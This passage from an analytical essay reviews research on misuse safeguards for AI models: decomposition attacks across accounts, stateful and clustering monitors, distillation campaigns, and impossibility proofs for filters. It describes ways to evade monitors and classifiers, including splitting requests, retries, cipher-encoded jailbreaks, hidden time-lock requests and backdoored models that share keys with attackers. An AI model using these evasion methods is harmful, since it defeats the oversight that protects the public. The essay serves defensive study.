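leakage = p′ × log(p′ / p)

The logarithm measures the relative change in belief, and multiplying by p′ makes the leakage small if the adversary's final belief is still low. For example, a rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold. With natural logarithms, the leakage is 1.98 in the first case and 0.02 in the second.

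In the experiment, a small model acting as the adversary broke questions about hazardous biology and chemistry into subquestions, put these to a larger model and used the replies to answer the original questions. Llama Guard screened the requests and replies, and the researchers used only questions that it flagged when they were asked directly. On the biology questions, average leakage from decomposition was 0.95 with one small model and 0.59 with another, compared with 0.43 and 0.28 respectively for a jailbreak that repeatedly rewrites the request.

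Llama Guard also flagged decomposition less often than the jailbreak. On biology, it flagged an average of 0.34 out of about six interactions per decomposition attack with one small model and 0.03 with the other, compared with 1.15 and 0.13 for the jailbreak. On chemistry, decomposition leaked significantly more information than the jailbreak with only one of the two small models.

### A limit on total leakage

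To stop an inferential adversary, a defence has to limit what the answers reveal together. Glukhov and colleagues require that the expected leakage from any k requests stay within a limit, ε. Checking every combination of requests is impractical, so they derive a bound from single answers. If each answer leaks at most ε₁ in expectation, then k answers leak at most kε₁, plus a term for how the answers depend on one another. That term is zero under some conditions, for example if the model always gives the same answer to the same question. The provider then has to keep each answer's leakage below ε/k to keep the total below ε.

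Glukhov and colleagues describe a simple defence that meets this limit. It returns the model's real answer with probability t and an empty one otherwise. If a real answer could leak at most L, then t = ε₁/L, or 1 if that is smaller. Suppose L is 2, which is about the leakage when belief rises from 10% to 90%, and the provider will tolerate a total of 0.5 over ten requests. Each answer may then leak ε₁ = 0.05, so t is 0.05/2, or 2.5%. Honest users whose requests come under the rule would get nothing 97.5% of the time. They also prove that any defence that meets the limit restricts what honest users can learn about closely related subjects.

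A provider could hardly use this defence as it stands, because it would have to know which questions are forbidden, what attackers already believe and how many requests they will make. An attacker who can open new accounts can make k as large as necessary. The bound is more useful for stating what any defence against decomposition would have to achieve.

### How much does splitting help?

To measure how much attackers gain by spreading a harmful task over many requests, researchers need tasks that a weak model can't do and a strong model refuses to do. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that existing tests failed to meet one or the other of these conditions. Weak models could complete many tasks that strong models refused, and two Claude models answered, rather than refused, more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a test of knowledge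 relevant to weapons.

They define uplift on a set of tasks T as

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

where r_attack is the share of tasks the attacker completes with the strong model's help and r_weak is the share that the weak model completes by itself.

GPT-4.1 rewrote WMDP questions to make them more dangerous, producing 4,800 candidates. Three strong models gave the same answer to 4,042 of them, and safety-trained Claude models refused 1,227 of those. The researchers then kept only questions that weak models got wrong in at least four of five runs, which left 50 in biology and some in cybersecurity. They treated the strong models' agreement as evidence that an answer was correct, so the answer key could contain errors that all three made.

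When asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly because it refused nearly all of them. The best of four jailbreaks raised this to 18.7%. An existing decomposition method reached 45.3%, and an improved version reached 50.6%. GPT-5 still refused many of the subquestions, answering 48.3% of them.

The rise from 1.3% to 50.6% overstates the uplift, because the questions are multiple-choice and the weak model scored about as well as guessing. If the rewritten questions kept WMDP's four options, guessing would score 25%. The uplift would then be about 25 percentage points, which is still a lot of help from a model that refuses almost every question when asked directly.

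Splitting a question into parts lowered accuracy on ordinary WMDP questions, which the strong model would answer directly, so the method is most useful against well-guarded models. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 64.7% of the dangerous questions directly, and jailbreaks worked better against it than splitting did.

### Keeping a record for each user

A classifier that reads one request at a time sees little evidence of harm when the harm is spread over many requests. Brown and colleagues measured the chance that Llama Guard would rate a random harmful request as more harmful than a random harmless one. A detector that guessed would score 0.50. Llama Guard scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on pieces of decomposed tasks. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

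A stateful defence addresses this by judging a request together with earlier ones. The simplest version reads a user's most recent requests. This works if many of them are harmful, but an attacker can add harmless questions until the incriminating ones are too old to be included. Brown and colleagues therefore kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, whatever their age, and had a model judge the list. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the chance of ranking a harmful user above a harmless one was 0.86, compared with 0.71 for judging single requests. With the smaller Llama Guard model, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

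Adding harmless requests still weakened this defence, because a larger share of the users it flagged were honest. The defence also assumes that the provider can connect all of an attacker's requests to one user. An attacker could split the requests across ten accounts, leaving each with a record too short to look suspicious.

### Looking for similar requests across accounts

The monitor in the 2026 paper by Brown and colleagues does not need to know who sent a request. It looks for similar requests from different accounts:

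1. A standard monitor rates how suspicious the new request is.
2. Another model converts the request and its context into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the system assigns it to the nearest cluster of earlier requests.
3. If the request is suspicious enough, or the cluster has accumulated several moderately suspicious ones, a language model reads the most suspicious examples together.
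4. That model decides whether they form part of an attack and allows or refuses the new request.

To test it, the researchers built an attack in which a weak open-weight model directed several GPT-5.2 agents. The weak model could not solve any of a set of difficult hacking exercises alone, but it solved between 36.7% and 40% of them by giving the agents narrow tasks without telling them the goal. A monitor that read one agent's session at a time caught this attack a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack.

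With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught between 81.1% and 87.2% of attacks and refused something in 2.35–3.09% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor caught 75% of attacks and refused something in 2.72% of harmless conversations. With a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and the standard one caught 55%, and each refused something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. Clustering helped in both tests, but it caught a smaller share of attacks when they were rarer, and they are presumably much rarer still in real traffic. Even the 1.47% refusal rate is about thirty times that of Anthropic's production classifiers, although the two systems handled different traffic.

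The researchers counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in it. This standard is generous to the monitor, because an attacker may try again after one refusal.

Six people who could see the monitor's scores and clusters then attacked it for two months. By renaming files or changing vocabulary, they could scatter an attack over neighbouring clusters. Similar wording is therefore a surface feature across many requests, as it is in a single prompt. The team revised the monitor to compare each request with several nearby clusters. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same jailbreak under different accounts. Brown and colleagues conclude that the monitor helps but does not solve the problem.

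### Identical traffic, different outcomes

Clustering can show that requests are similar, but the harm depends on who receives the answers. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, therefore distinguish a linkable group from an access coalition. A linkable group is a set of requests the service can connect, for example through an account or their timing. An access coalition is a party that can combine all the answers it receives. A coalition's requests can fall into many linkable groups, and a single group can include requests from unrelated people.

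A service may be provably unable to tell whether an attack is taking place. Suppose that a task needs answers A, B and C, and that three apparently unconnected accounts each ask for one. The same person may control all three accounts and can then complete the task, or the accounts may belong to three strangers who never share anything. The service receives the same words from the same accounts in the same order in both cases, so any rule it follows will allow or block the same requests in both. If it allows all three, it enables an attack in the first case and serves three honest customers in the second.

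Analyzing the requests further doesn't help, because the proof also covers anything the service derives from them, including the model's answers, classifier scores and internal activations. Even a perfect probe could show only what each answer would contribute to the task, not where the answer would go.

The defender can still block some requests and accept the cost. To stop a task, it needs to block only one of the necessary pieces, so it should choose the piece that the fewest honest users want. Suppose that attackers get one attempt and that nothing distinguishes their requests from honest ones. Let D be the number of honest requests for that piece during an attack, and B the number of them that the defender blocks on average. For a single task, Sun and colleagues show that the lowest achievable rate of attack success is

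max(0, 1 − B/D)

If 20 honest users want the piece, the defender has to block 10 of them on average to stop half the attacks, and all 20 to stop every attack. The defender blocks few honest users if hardly any of them want the piece. A piece that no honest user wanted would be an ideal feature to detect, because blocking it would stop every attack without affecting honest users. The result is discouraging because Sun and colleagues study tasks made entirely of pieces that honest users also request.

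### When honest users are recognisable

The defender can do better if honest users return under the same identities. Suppose a company's programmers regularly request a certain function through one account, while attackers always use new accounts. The provider can block the first request for that function from any new account. This stops an attacker who makes only one attempt and rarely affects the programmers.

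Sun and colleagues used their own data to calculate how much this matters. If the honest requests for each piece came through a stable group, the defender could stop all single-attempt attacks by denying about 0.80% of those honest requests. If each honest user's project came through a new identity, as the attacks did, the defender would have to deny 17.54%. Only the grouping of honest users differed between the two cases. Real traffic probably lies in between, since even a service with loyal customers gets new ones every day.

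### A blocked attacker can try again

A low rate of wrongful blocking leaves most attacks unaffected. Suppose a task needs four pieces and the defender blocks each request independently with probability 1%. With one try per piece, the attacker's chance of getting all four is 0.99⁴, or about 96%. With one retry per piece, the chance of getting a given piece is 1 − 0.01², and the chance of getting all four is about 99.96%.

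Much stricter blocking doesn't solve this. Blocking half of all requests would make the service useless to honest customers. An attacker who needs four pieces and tries once for each would then succeed only 6% of the time. But with up to five attempts at each piece, the chance of getting a given piece is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%, and the whole attack succeeds about 88% of the time.

Retries also help attackers when honest users are recognisable, a case that otherwise favours the defender. If the defender may deny no more than 1% of honest requests for the same pieces, it can stop every attack that tries each piece only once. But Sun and colleagues calculate that 37% of attacks succeed with two attempts at each piece and 92% with sixteen.

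Attackers can also learn from each block. In a simulation, an attacker using a standard learning algorithm saw only whether the service allowed each request, and used that to adjust the form of later ones. It succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for an attacker that never adjusted. The defender learns much less, because a block doesn't reveal whether the request came from an attacker or an honest user.

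### The test on 91 tasks

Sun and colleagues tested these conclusions on synthetic programming tasks that had an unauthorised purpose, and ran them only in a sandbox. Two commercial models had to refuse each complete task, and the attacker's own model, a version of Qwen without refusals, had to fail at it alone. The attacker's model then split the task into one request per operation (a piece of functionality). The protected service had to answer every request correctly, and the combined answers had to pass a test of the complete task. Of 491 tasks, 262 met these conditions.

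The main experiments used 91 tasks with 365 operations in total, about four per task, and 11,393 matched harmless requests, which asked for the same operations in innocent settings. The researchers tested eight practical defences, one defence with privileged information, and no defence. A defence could deny at most 1% of the matched requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic.

On kinds of task new to the defences, every defence that stayed within both limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first attempt, and all attacks succeeded within two. On more familiar kinds, the best defence within the limits still let 97.6% succeed on the first attempt.

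The privileged defence was told exactly which operation each request would provide. It stopped every attack when it kept a single record for all users, but it also denied more than 22% of the matched requests. When it kept a separate record for each linkable group, attackers with new identities always succeeded. A hypothetical defence with information about who combined the answers would stop every attack without denying any honest request. The privileged defence therefore mainly lacked information about who held the answers.

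Their version of the clustering monitor blocked no attacks within the limits, although the monitor had succeeded in an earlier test. The harmless traffic in that test came from ordinary programming and web tasks, so attack requests could stand out by subject. Here, the matched harmless requests were for the same functions as the attacks.

How well a defence works in practice depends on how many honest users want each piece, and nobody outside the providers can easily measure that. With only one matched harmless request for each attack request, the most successful practical defence within the limits let about 40% of new kinds of attack succeed at the first attempt and 84% within five. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed their harmless requests rather than drawing them from real traffic. A rare laboratory technique might have far fewer honest users than a common programming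 function, so these results don't establish how hard it would be to detect a biological task split across many requests.

In another respect, the test favored defenders, because it assumed that no honest user ever collects all the pieces of a harmful task. A security tester might do that, and knowing who holds the answers would then not reveal what the person intends to do with them.

### When the attacker needs a large quantity

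A task split into four pieces leaves few traces, but some goals require millions of requests. One is copying a model by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, but a competitor can also do it without permission if it can collect enough answers.

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to the Chinese developers DeepSeek (over 150,000 exchanges), Moonshot AI (over 3.4 million) and MiniMax (over 13 million). The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that the company later attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. That traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges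 a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Keeping each account to an unremarkable 20 a day would have taken about 150,000 accounts.

A single request in such a campaign can look ordinary. Anthropic looks for very large numbers of repetitive requests that focus on a few abilities useful for training a model. In DeepSeek's case, accounts shared payment methods and sent identical traffic patterns at coordinated times. Sun and colleagues assume a careful attacker can avoid these links between identities. That is presumably harder with thousands of accounts than with four, because the operator has to automate the work and pay for it.

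Copying a model takes many requests, but a narrower goal evidently takes fewer, since DeepSeek's campaign was about a hundredth the size of MiniMax's. A high volume of requests isn't enough to identify copying, because a large business may also send millions. Attackers use this to hide. One proxy network, which resold access to Claude, controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed copying with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

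In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) warned in the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* that copiers also divide their traffic among several providers and platforms so that no single one sees the whole pattern. The agencies advise companies to share information and to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. They also recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected copiers to make them less valuable. But the advisory describes copiers that check the quality of the answers to detect such changes. An honest customer flagged by mistake would also get worse answers without being told.

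In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data that copiers collected by around 90–99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) says the safeguards restrict access to Claude's reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. Yang Liang (2026), in the Chinese technology site DoNews, adds that Anthropic reported a false positive rate below 0.1% and had banned tens of thousands of accounts.

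Some of this success therefore seems to come from withholding what copiers most want, rather than from identifying them. Copiers might still make do with final answers. But partial protection helps much more here than against a task with four pieces, because an attacker who needs only four answers can keep trying until they all arrive, while a copier who gets a tenth of the data has a tenth of the training material, or must spend far more to collect the rest.

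### Making the collection visible again

The provider can't tell from the requests who will combine the answers, so it needs information from elsewhere or some control over how people use the answers. Sun and colleagues suggest measures such as reliable identity checks, payment, limits on the number of requests and restrictions on tools.

Identity checks help because they make the linkable groups match the people who receive the answers more closely. If each person can have only one account, that account's record includes every piece the person requests. Friends can still share answers, and criminals can use stolen identities. The attacker may also get some pieces from another company or from an open-weight model. Checks also reduce privacy and make access harder, although Sun and colleagues mention credentials designed to protect privacy.

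Charging for new accounts makes splitting a task more expensive, but not impossible. If each new identity costs $10, an attacker who needs four pieces and makes up to two attempts at each, using a new identity every time, would spend at most $80. Replacing the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February report would cost $240,000. A fee could therefore discourage large-scale copying, but it would hardly deter a determined attacker with a short task. A limit on retries would work better against that attacker, as long as opening a new account did not reset it.

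A provider can also apply controls after the model answers. If an agent works in the provider's sandbox, the provider can see the assembled program when it runs, even if separate requests produced the parts. Similarly, when ransomware attackers divided the encryption among several processes, defenders could still see the changes on one disk. The provider can give agents only the permissions their task requires and ask for proof of authorisation before an agent acts on someone else's system. An attacker who copies the answers to a private computer escapes these controls. But if the goal is to break into a network, the combined attack still has to reach the victim's machines, where the victim's defences may detect it.

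## What do the impossibility theorems prove?

One of the proven limits on detectors is that a service cannot always tell one attacker with several accounts from several strangers. Whether a theorem of this kind means that no safeguard can work depends on which detectors it covers, what it assumes about the program or model they guard, and whether it rules out every useful detector or only a perfect one.

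### A virus that runs its own detector

The oldest of these results is in Cohen's *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), which shows that no detector can correctly determine, for every program, whether it is a virus, meaning a program that infects other programs. Suppose such a detector, D, exists. Someone could then write a program that runs D on itself and does the opposite of what D predicts. If D reports a virus, the program does nothing, and if D reports a harmless program, it infects other programs, so D is wrong in both cases.

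A problem is undecidable if no program can solve it correctly for every input and always finish. Cohen's *Computer Viruses* (1987) concluded that defence against viruses was infeasible in large classes of systems.

Antivirus software turned out to be useful despite the impossibility proof. Evans explains in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that the proof rules out only a detector that is right about every possible program, and gives no estimate of how often a detector must be wrong. A detector can avoid missing viruses by flagging everything, or avoid false alarms by flagging nothing, so companies look for a tolerable compromise between missed viruses and false alarms.

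Cohen had made a similar point with a virus whose first line was always 1234567. A detector can look for that line, but the virus's writer can then change it to 123456. Cohen suggested that, to catch most viruses, defenders might have to flag some harmless programs and miss some viruses. Bueno, Compton and colleagues, in *Detecting Traditional Packers, Decisively*, cite a later proof by Chess and White that some viruses have no error-free detector, even when an analyst fully understands them.

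The proofs also assume a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in theory a detector could run a program until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state and began to repeat itself. This is hopeless in practice because even 16 kilobytes of memory have 2^131,072 possible states, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

Bueno and colleagues studied a more modest task, detecting whether a program unpacks hidden code and runs it. They proved that this is undecidable in general but decidable if the program's memory is limited. If its running time is limited, the task is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly, though many cases may be easy. Under realistic limits, the task is therefore possible but can be very hard in the worst case.

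### Programs that a model writes

In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues applied similar reasoning to language models. They started from Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no algorithm can determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, if some programs have the property and others don't. Virus detection is a special case. Since language models can write programs, no filter can determine for every possible program whether running it would do harm.

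The theorem does not strictly apply to a real model, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, because a model's answers have a maximum length. Only finitely many programs fit within that length, so a complete list of correct verdicts exists, although nobody could compile it. Judging what a program will do is still hard in practice, as decades of malware detection have shown. But a filter can refuse programs whose behaviour it can't determine, or run them in a sandbox for a limited time.

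Rice's theorem also doesn't apply to most other harmful answers. Instructions for making a toxin, for example, are for a person to follow, and an expert can usually judge them by reading them.

Glukhov and colleagues extend the argument to prompts. A prompt can contain a program that tells the model how to decode the request and encode the answer, and a filter may have no general way to predict the result without running the model. However, the provider will run the model anyway, so a classifier that reads the exchange can examine what the model wrote.

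### Why a filter on answers must permit everything or nothing

The same paper proves another theorem that does hold for answers of limited length. It concerns invertible recodings, which turn each possible text into a different one or leave it unchanged, in such a way that anyone who knows the recoding can recover the original. A cipher is an example. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The filter reads only the answer and does not know which recodings the user knows.
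- The model can apply any recoding that the user asks for.
- If the filter must block a text, it must also block every recoded version that the user can turn back into that text.

Under these assumptions, the filter must permit every possible answer or none.

To prove this, suppose the filter permits a soup recipe, a, and blocks instructions for a weapon, b. Let g be the recoding that swaps a and b and leaves every other text unchanged. If a user who knows g asks for the weapon instructions in recoded form, the model writes the soup recipe, and the user swaps it back to get the weapon instructions. The filter should therefore have blocked the soup recipe, which contradicts the assumption. The argument works for any permitted text and any blocked one, so the filter cannot permit some texts and block others.

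This particular recoding would be useless to an attacker, who would already need the complete weapon instructions to describe the swap. An attacker without those instructions needs a general method, such as encryption. However, encrypted text usually looks like random characters, and a filter can block unreadable answers. Innocent substitute words would get past such a filter, but the prompt has to define them.

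An exchange classifier breaks the first assumption because it also reads the prompt, where it can usually find the recoding. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their theorem does not cover such classifiers, or probes, but they point to a possible way around classifiers that read the prompt. Standard cryptographic methods let two parties agree on a secret key even if someone else reads every message between them. A user and a model with suitable tools could in principle do this, and an exchange classifier could then detect that they were agreeing on a key but not what the key was. The classifier could still block the conversation at that point, much as Anthropic's first input classifier blocked attempts to agree on a code.

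The second assumption was unrealistic in 2023, when models made many mistakes applying ciphers. It has become more realistic because newer models lose less accuracy when working with disguised text, and a model that can run code can use a program to do the recoding.

Under the third assumption, any answer that could carry forbidden content counts as carrying it. Nearly everyone who asks for a soup recipe gets a recipe with no coded message in it. A provider that accepts a small chance of missing a coded message can let soup recipes through, and the theorem sets no lower limit on that chance.

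The paper also describes decomposition attacks, which it calls "mosaic prompts".

### Requests that take time to unlock

A filter that reads the prompt may still not have time to decode it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, base their main theorem on this problem. They use time-lock puzzles, which Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) compares to a box that nobody can open before a set time.

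The best-known time-lock puzzle relies on repeated squaring. Its creator multiplies two secret prime numbers, p and q, to get n, and chooses a starting number r. To solve the puzzle, someone has to square r, divide by n, keep the remainder, square that, and so on, t times in all:

solution = r^(2^t) mod n

Each squaring needs the result of the previous one, so using more computers at once does not help. But the creator can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent 2^t with a much smaller one:

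e = 2^t mod (p − 1)(q − 1)

Suppose p is 5, q is 11 and r is 2, so n is 55. Squaring r ten times modulo n gives 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 and 16. Someone who knows p and q can instead divide 2^10, or 1,024, by (p − 1)(q − 1), or 40, and use the remainder, 24, as the exponent. Computing 2^24 mod 55 also gives 16 and takes five multiplications. For a million squarings, the shortcut would still take fewer than ten multiplications. Real puzzles use enormous primes because anyone who can factor n can take the shortcut too.

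The puzzle's creator can use its solution as a key to encrypt a harmful request. A filter could block a prompt of long random numbers, so Ball and colleagues hide the puzzle and the encrypted request in ordinary text. A program that generates innocent prompts chooses randomly between possible next words. Their method instead makes those choices using the puzzle and the encrypted request. Both look random to anyone who has not solved the puzzle, so the resulting prompts look innocent. Ball and colleagues then construct a model that recovers the choices from the text, solves the puzzle and answers the hidden request.

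They prove that a filter much faster than this model cannot reliably distinguish the two kinds of prompt, if repeated squaring is as slow as cryptographers believe. The filter can stop the attack only by blocking innocent prompts as well.

Each of these malicious prompts contains a locked request, which is a feature the attack must keep. The filter fails because it cannot compute that feature in time. A necessary feature therefore helps a defender only if a detector can recognise it with the time and computing power available.

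### How much faster is "much faster"?

If the model takes about t steps, the theorem covers filters that take fewer than roughly t^ε steps, for some constant ε between 0 and 1. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) likewise state the result for filters that use substantially less computation than the model.

Which filters the theorem covers depends heavily on ε. For a model that takes a trillion steps, an ε of 0.5 would limit the theorem to filters that take up to about a million steps, a millionth of the model's total. An ε of 0.9 would raise that limit to about 63 billion steps, or 6% of the total. These figures are only illustrative, because the theorem describes what happens as t grows and does not give a value for ε.

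*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch et al., 2026), the conference version of the paper, argues that the gap is realistic because Llama Guard 4 has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models. But a filter ten or a hundred times smaller than its model is not necessarily weak enough for the theorem to apply. Anthropic's first practical classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Cost is not the same as the number of successive steps, but such a system is clearly not negligible next to the model it guards.

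### Some models, not all models

The theorem states that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is some model that a fast filter cannot protect. It does not state that fast filters fail for every model. An ordinary model would answer only the innocent question in the prompt, because it was not trained to look for a puzzle in the choice of words. *Quanta Magazine*'s article goes further than the theorem by suggesting that the result should hold for any filter-based system.

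Ball and colleagues accept that their model's behavior is contrived, but give two reasons to take it seriously. First, an outside body that cannot inspect a company's model needs a filter that works for any model. Second, theoretical weaknesses sometimes become practical ones. In 2016, a thief stole over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network by exploiting a kind of flaw that had seemed artificial.

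The first reason is a good one for a regulator, but it applies less to a company that trained the model itself and wants to stop users from misusing it, because the company doesn't have to protect every conceivable model. It still has to make sure that nobody has planted a hidden mode in its own model. Ordinary testing might miss one, because the model in the proof is designed to behave exactly like a normal model on almost all innocent prompts.

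In a follow-up study, Jaiden Fairoze and others showed that a much simpler attack worked on real systems. According to Quanta Magazine, they used substitution ciphers that models such as Gemini and Grok could decode but their filters could not. In Ball and colleagues' experiments, encoding known jailbreaks raised the share that got past a version of Llama Guard from 34% to between 66% and 88%, depending on the encoding.

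These attacks exploit the same difference in ability, but the theorem does not guarantee they will keep working. "We didn't really use any actual cryptography," Fairoze told the magazine. A developer can train a filter to recognise a simple cipher, or to block anything that looks like one. Anthropic's classifiers stopped most of the jailbreaks in the Claude study described earlier, many of which used ciphers.

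### Models that cooperate with the attacker

Ball and colleagues also prove results about much more powerful filters, but these results hold only if the model helps the attacker. In one version, the model and the attacker share a secret key. The attacker encrypts a harmful request and hides it in an innocent-looking prompt, and the model decrypts it. In another, anyone can encrypt a request with the model's public key, but that key does not help the filter decrypt it. Even a filter with more computing power than the model cannot detect these requests, as long as it cannot break the encryption.

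A model would not normally have such a key, so these theorems describe a backdoor (a hidden way in that someone has built into the model) more than a jailbreak that a user might discover.

The theorem about output filters also needs a specially built model that hides a harmful message in a time-lock puzzle, within an answer that looks like any other. The user doesn't need to share a secret with the model, which the recoding theorem requires, and can unlock the message by spending enough time on the puzzle. A filter has to decide in less time than that, so it can fail even if it takes longer than the model did to write the answer.

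Ball and colleagues state the theorem using a measure of harm that is applied to the answer after the message is unlocked. Neither the filter nor the model has access to this measure. The definition makes more sense if a real user could open the puzzle in a day and the filter has only a few seconds. But under this definition the harm is hard to detect because the model has hidden it, so the theorem does not show that ordinary dangerous instructions are hard to recognise.

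Some filters rewrite prompts before passing them on, which could destroy a hidden request that depends on exact wording. Ball and colleagues show that a hidden request can survive rewriting if it is embedded like a robust watermark, a statistical pattern that marks text as a model's work. The request survives only edits that the watermark can withstand, and no known watermark withstands all edits. A thorough paraphrase might therefore remove a request that the filter could not detect, but it might also change what honest users meant.

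### What would undermine the proofs?

Cohen's theorem, Rice's theorem and the recoding theorem do not depend on cryptography. The results by Ball and colleagues mostly do.

| What the theorem rules out | What the model must do | Cryptographic assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Input filters much faster than the model | Find and solve hidden puzzles | Nobody can greatly speed up repeated squaring without knowing p and q |
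| All efficient input filters | Share a secret key with the attacker | One-way functions exist |
| All efficient input filters | Obey requests encrypted with its public key | Secure public-key encryption exists |
| All efficient output filters | Hide locked messages in its answers | Nobody can greatly speed up repeated squaring without knowing p and q |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that any exist, although most of modern cryptography depends on them. Breaking one encryption method would not prove that none exist, because another function might still be one-way.

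The time-lock results are more fragile because they depend on one particular puzzle. In 2025, Ball and colleagues wrote that decades of experience supported its security. But a fast way to find p and q would break it, and a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could find them quickly. Cryptographers have designed newer puzzles that may resist quantum computers. Ball and colleagues leave open whether their theorem holds for those, mainly because their proof needs a puzzle that looks completely random.

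If someone broke the squaring puzzle, this proof would fail, but that would not make fast filters reliable. One version of the shared-key attack would work despite any advance in codebreaking, because the model and the attacker share a random key as long as the request and use it only once. The encrypted request then reveals nothing about the original, however powerful the filter is.

### Does judgment have to be part of intelligence?

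Ball and colleagues conclude in their 2025 paper that nobody can separate an AI system's intelligence from its judgment. They argue that a weak filter cannot judge what a strong model is doing, and that a filter as strong as the model would have to be trustworthy itself. If developers had such a filter, they could use it instead of the model. The argument is directed at "Scientist AI", a system proposed by Yoshua Bengio and others that would explain the world without pursuing goals of its own and could check the actions of less trustworthy systems.

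The theorems do not establish this conclusion. They concern filters that sit outside the model and have no access to its internal workings, and the main theorem also requires the filter to be much faster than the model. Although it would be expensive, a developer could run a second copy of the same model, trained only to judge requests and answers. The copy would be as intelligent as the original, but its judgment would be separate. The developer would have a reason to keep both, because only the original has to be helpful to users and an attacker would have to mislead both.

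Ball and colleagues dropped the claim about judgment from the title and abstract of the 2026 version. They now conclude that filtering requires access to the model's internals and about as much computing power as the model uses. This is closer to what they proved, but the requirement applies only to a guarantee that covers every possible model. A filter that uses little computing power can still work well for a particular model and the attacks it actually faces. The theorems also don't show that a filter with more computing power and full access will succeed.

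They also write that the only way to judge how harmful an answer is, ultimately, is to carry it out in the world. This holds for the measure of harm in their proof, but a chemist can recognise instructions for a toxin without making it.

### The remedies that remain

The main theorem doesn't cover a filter as capable as the model, but the versions with secret or public keys do. The compute such a filter needs is a problem if it has to read everything. A cascade needs less compute, but a lightweight first stage that reads only text brings back the original weakness.

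A probe that needs little compute avoids this difficulty, because the theorems about external filters do not cover detectors that read the model's internals. Once the model has solved the puzzle that hides a request, a probe can check the activations for the request without solving the puzzle itself, although real probes are imperfect. Developers and auditors with access to the internals can also look for hidden keys and unusual modes of behaviour before the model is deployed.

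Limiting what a model can say provides firmer guarantees but makes it less useful. Glukhov and colleagues suggest restricting its outputs to approved templates. For example, an email assistant might summarise a message only as a meeting request, an invoice reminder or one of a few dozen other types. The provider can check every template in advance, and an encrypted answer is extremely unlikely to match one by chance.

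Even then, a model that follows the attacker's instructions can send information through its choice of answer. With two permitted answers, it can send one bit per request, and with 1,000 it can send about ten. A page of 2,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 16,000 requests in the first case and about 1,600 in the second. Limiting the number of requests therefore makes the restriction much stronger.

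Glukhov and colleagues argue that misuse should be treated as a security problem and propose access control, which does not require a filter to understand the text. The designer gives each user, tool and data source a level of trust, and a tool carries out instructions only from someone at its own level or above. If strangers have no right to use the email tool, they cannot make an agent email company files, however they word the request. This protects against harmful actions but not against dangerous information that a user only has to read. To limit access to such information, a provider can reserve the most dangerous subjects for users whose identity and purpose it has checked.

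## What does this approach cost honest users?

Reserving dangerous subjects for vetted users inconveniences unvetted users who have good reasons to ask about them. Any detector built on a feature that attacks need can also stop honest users, because harmless uses can share that feature. For example, harmless PDFs can contain JavaScript. When attacks are rare, most of the people a detector stops have done nothing wrong, even if the detector is very accurate.

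### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a provider handles 10 million exchanges a day, 100 of them attacks, and its detector catches all 100. With a false positive rate of 0.05%, the detector also flags about 5,000 harmless exchanges. The share of flags that are correct is

100 / (100 + 5,000) ≈ 2%

A false positive rate of 0.38% produces about 38,000 false flags, and only about 0.3% of all flags are correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the rate would have to fall to 0.001%, or one harmless exchange in 100,000.

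The two rates are the refusal rates of Anthropic's production classifiers and of the 2025 version by Sharma and colleagues. Both include correct refusals, but these have a negligible effect when attacks are as rare as in the example.

Whether a provider can tolerate so many mistakes depends on what it does with flagged exchanges. If it only blocks the answer, and the mistakes are spread evenly, an honest person who sends 20 messages a day loses one answer about every 100 days. In practice, the mistakes fall mostly on people whose work resembles an attack. If all 5,000 fell on 1% of the traffic, such as questions from virologists and security testers, each of those users would lose 5% of their answers, or one a day at 20 messages a day.

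Human review is expensive at this scale. At five minutes per flag, reviewing 5,100 flags a day would take 425 hours, the full working day of about 53 people. At the higher rate, the provider would need nearly 400 reviewers. Reviewers would also read about 50 honest users' conversations for every attack they found.

Banning an account after a single flag could remove thousands of honest customers a day to catch at most 100 attackers. Waiting for several flags would help if mistakes fell randomly across users, but some people are flagged repeatedly because of their profession. A virologist whose work triggers one false flag a day would soon reach any reasonable limit.

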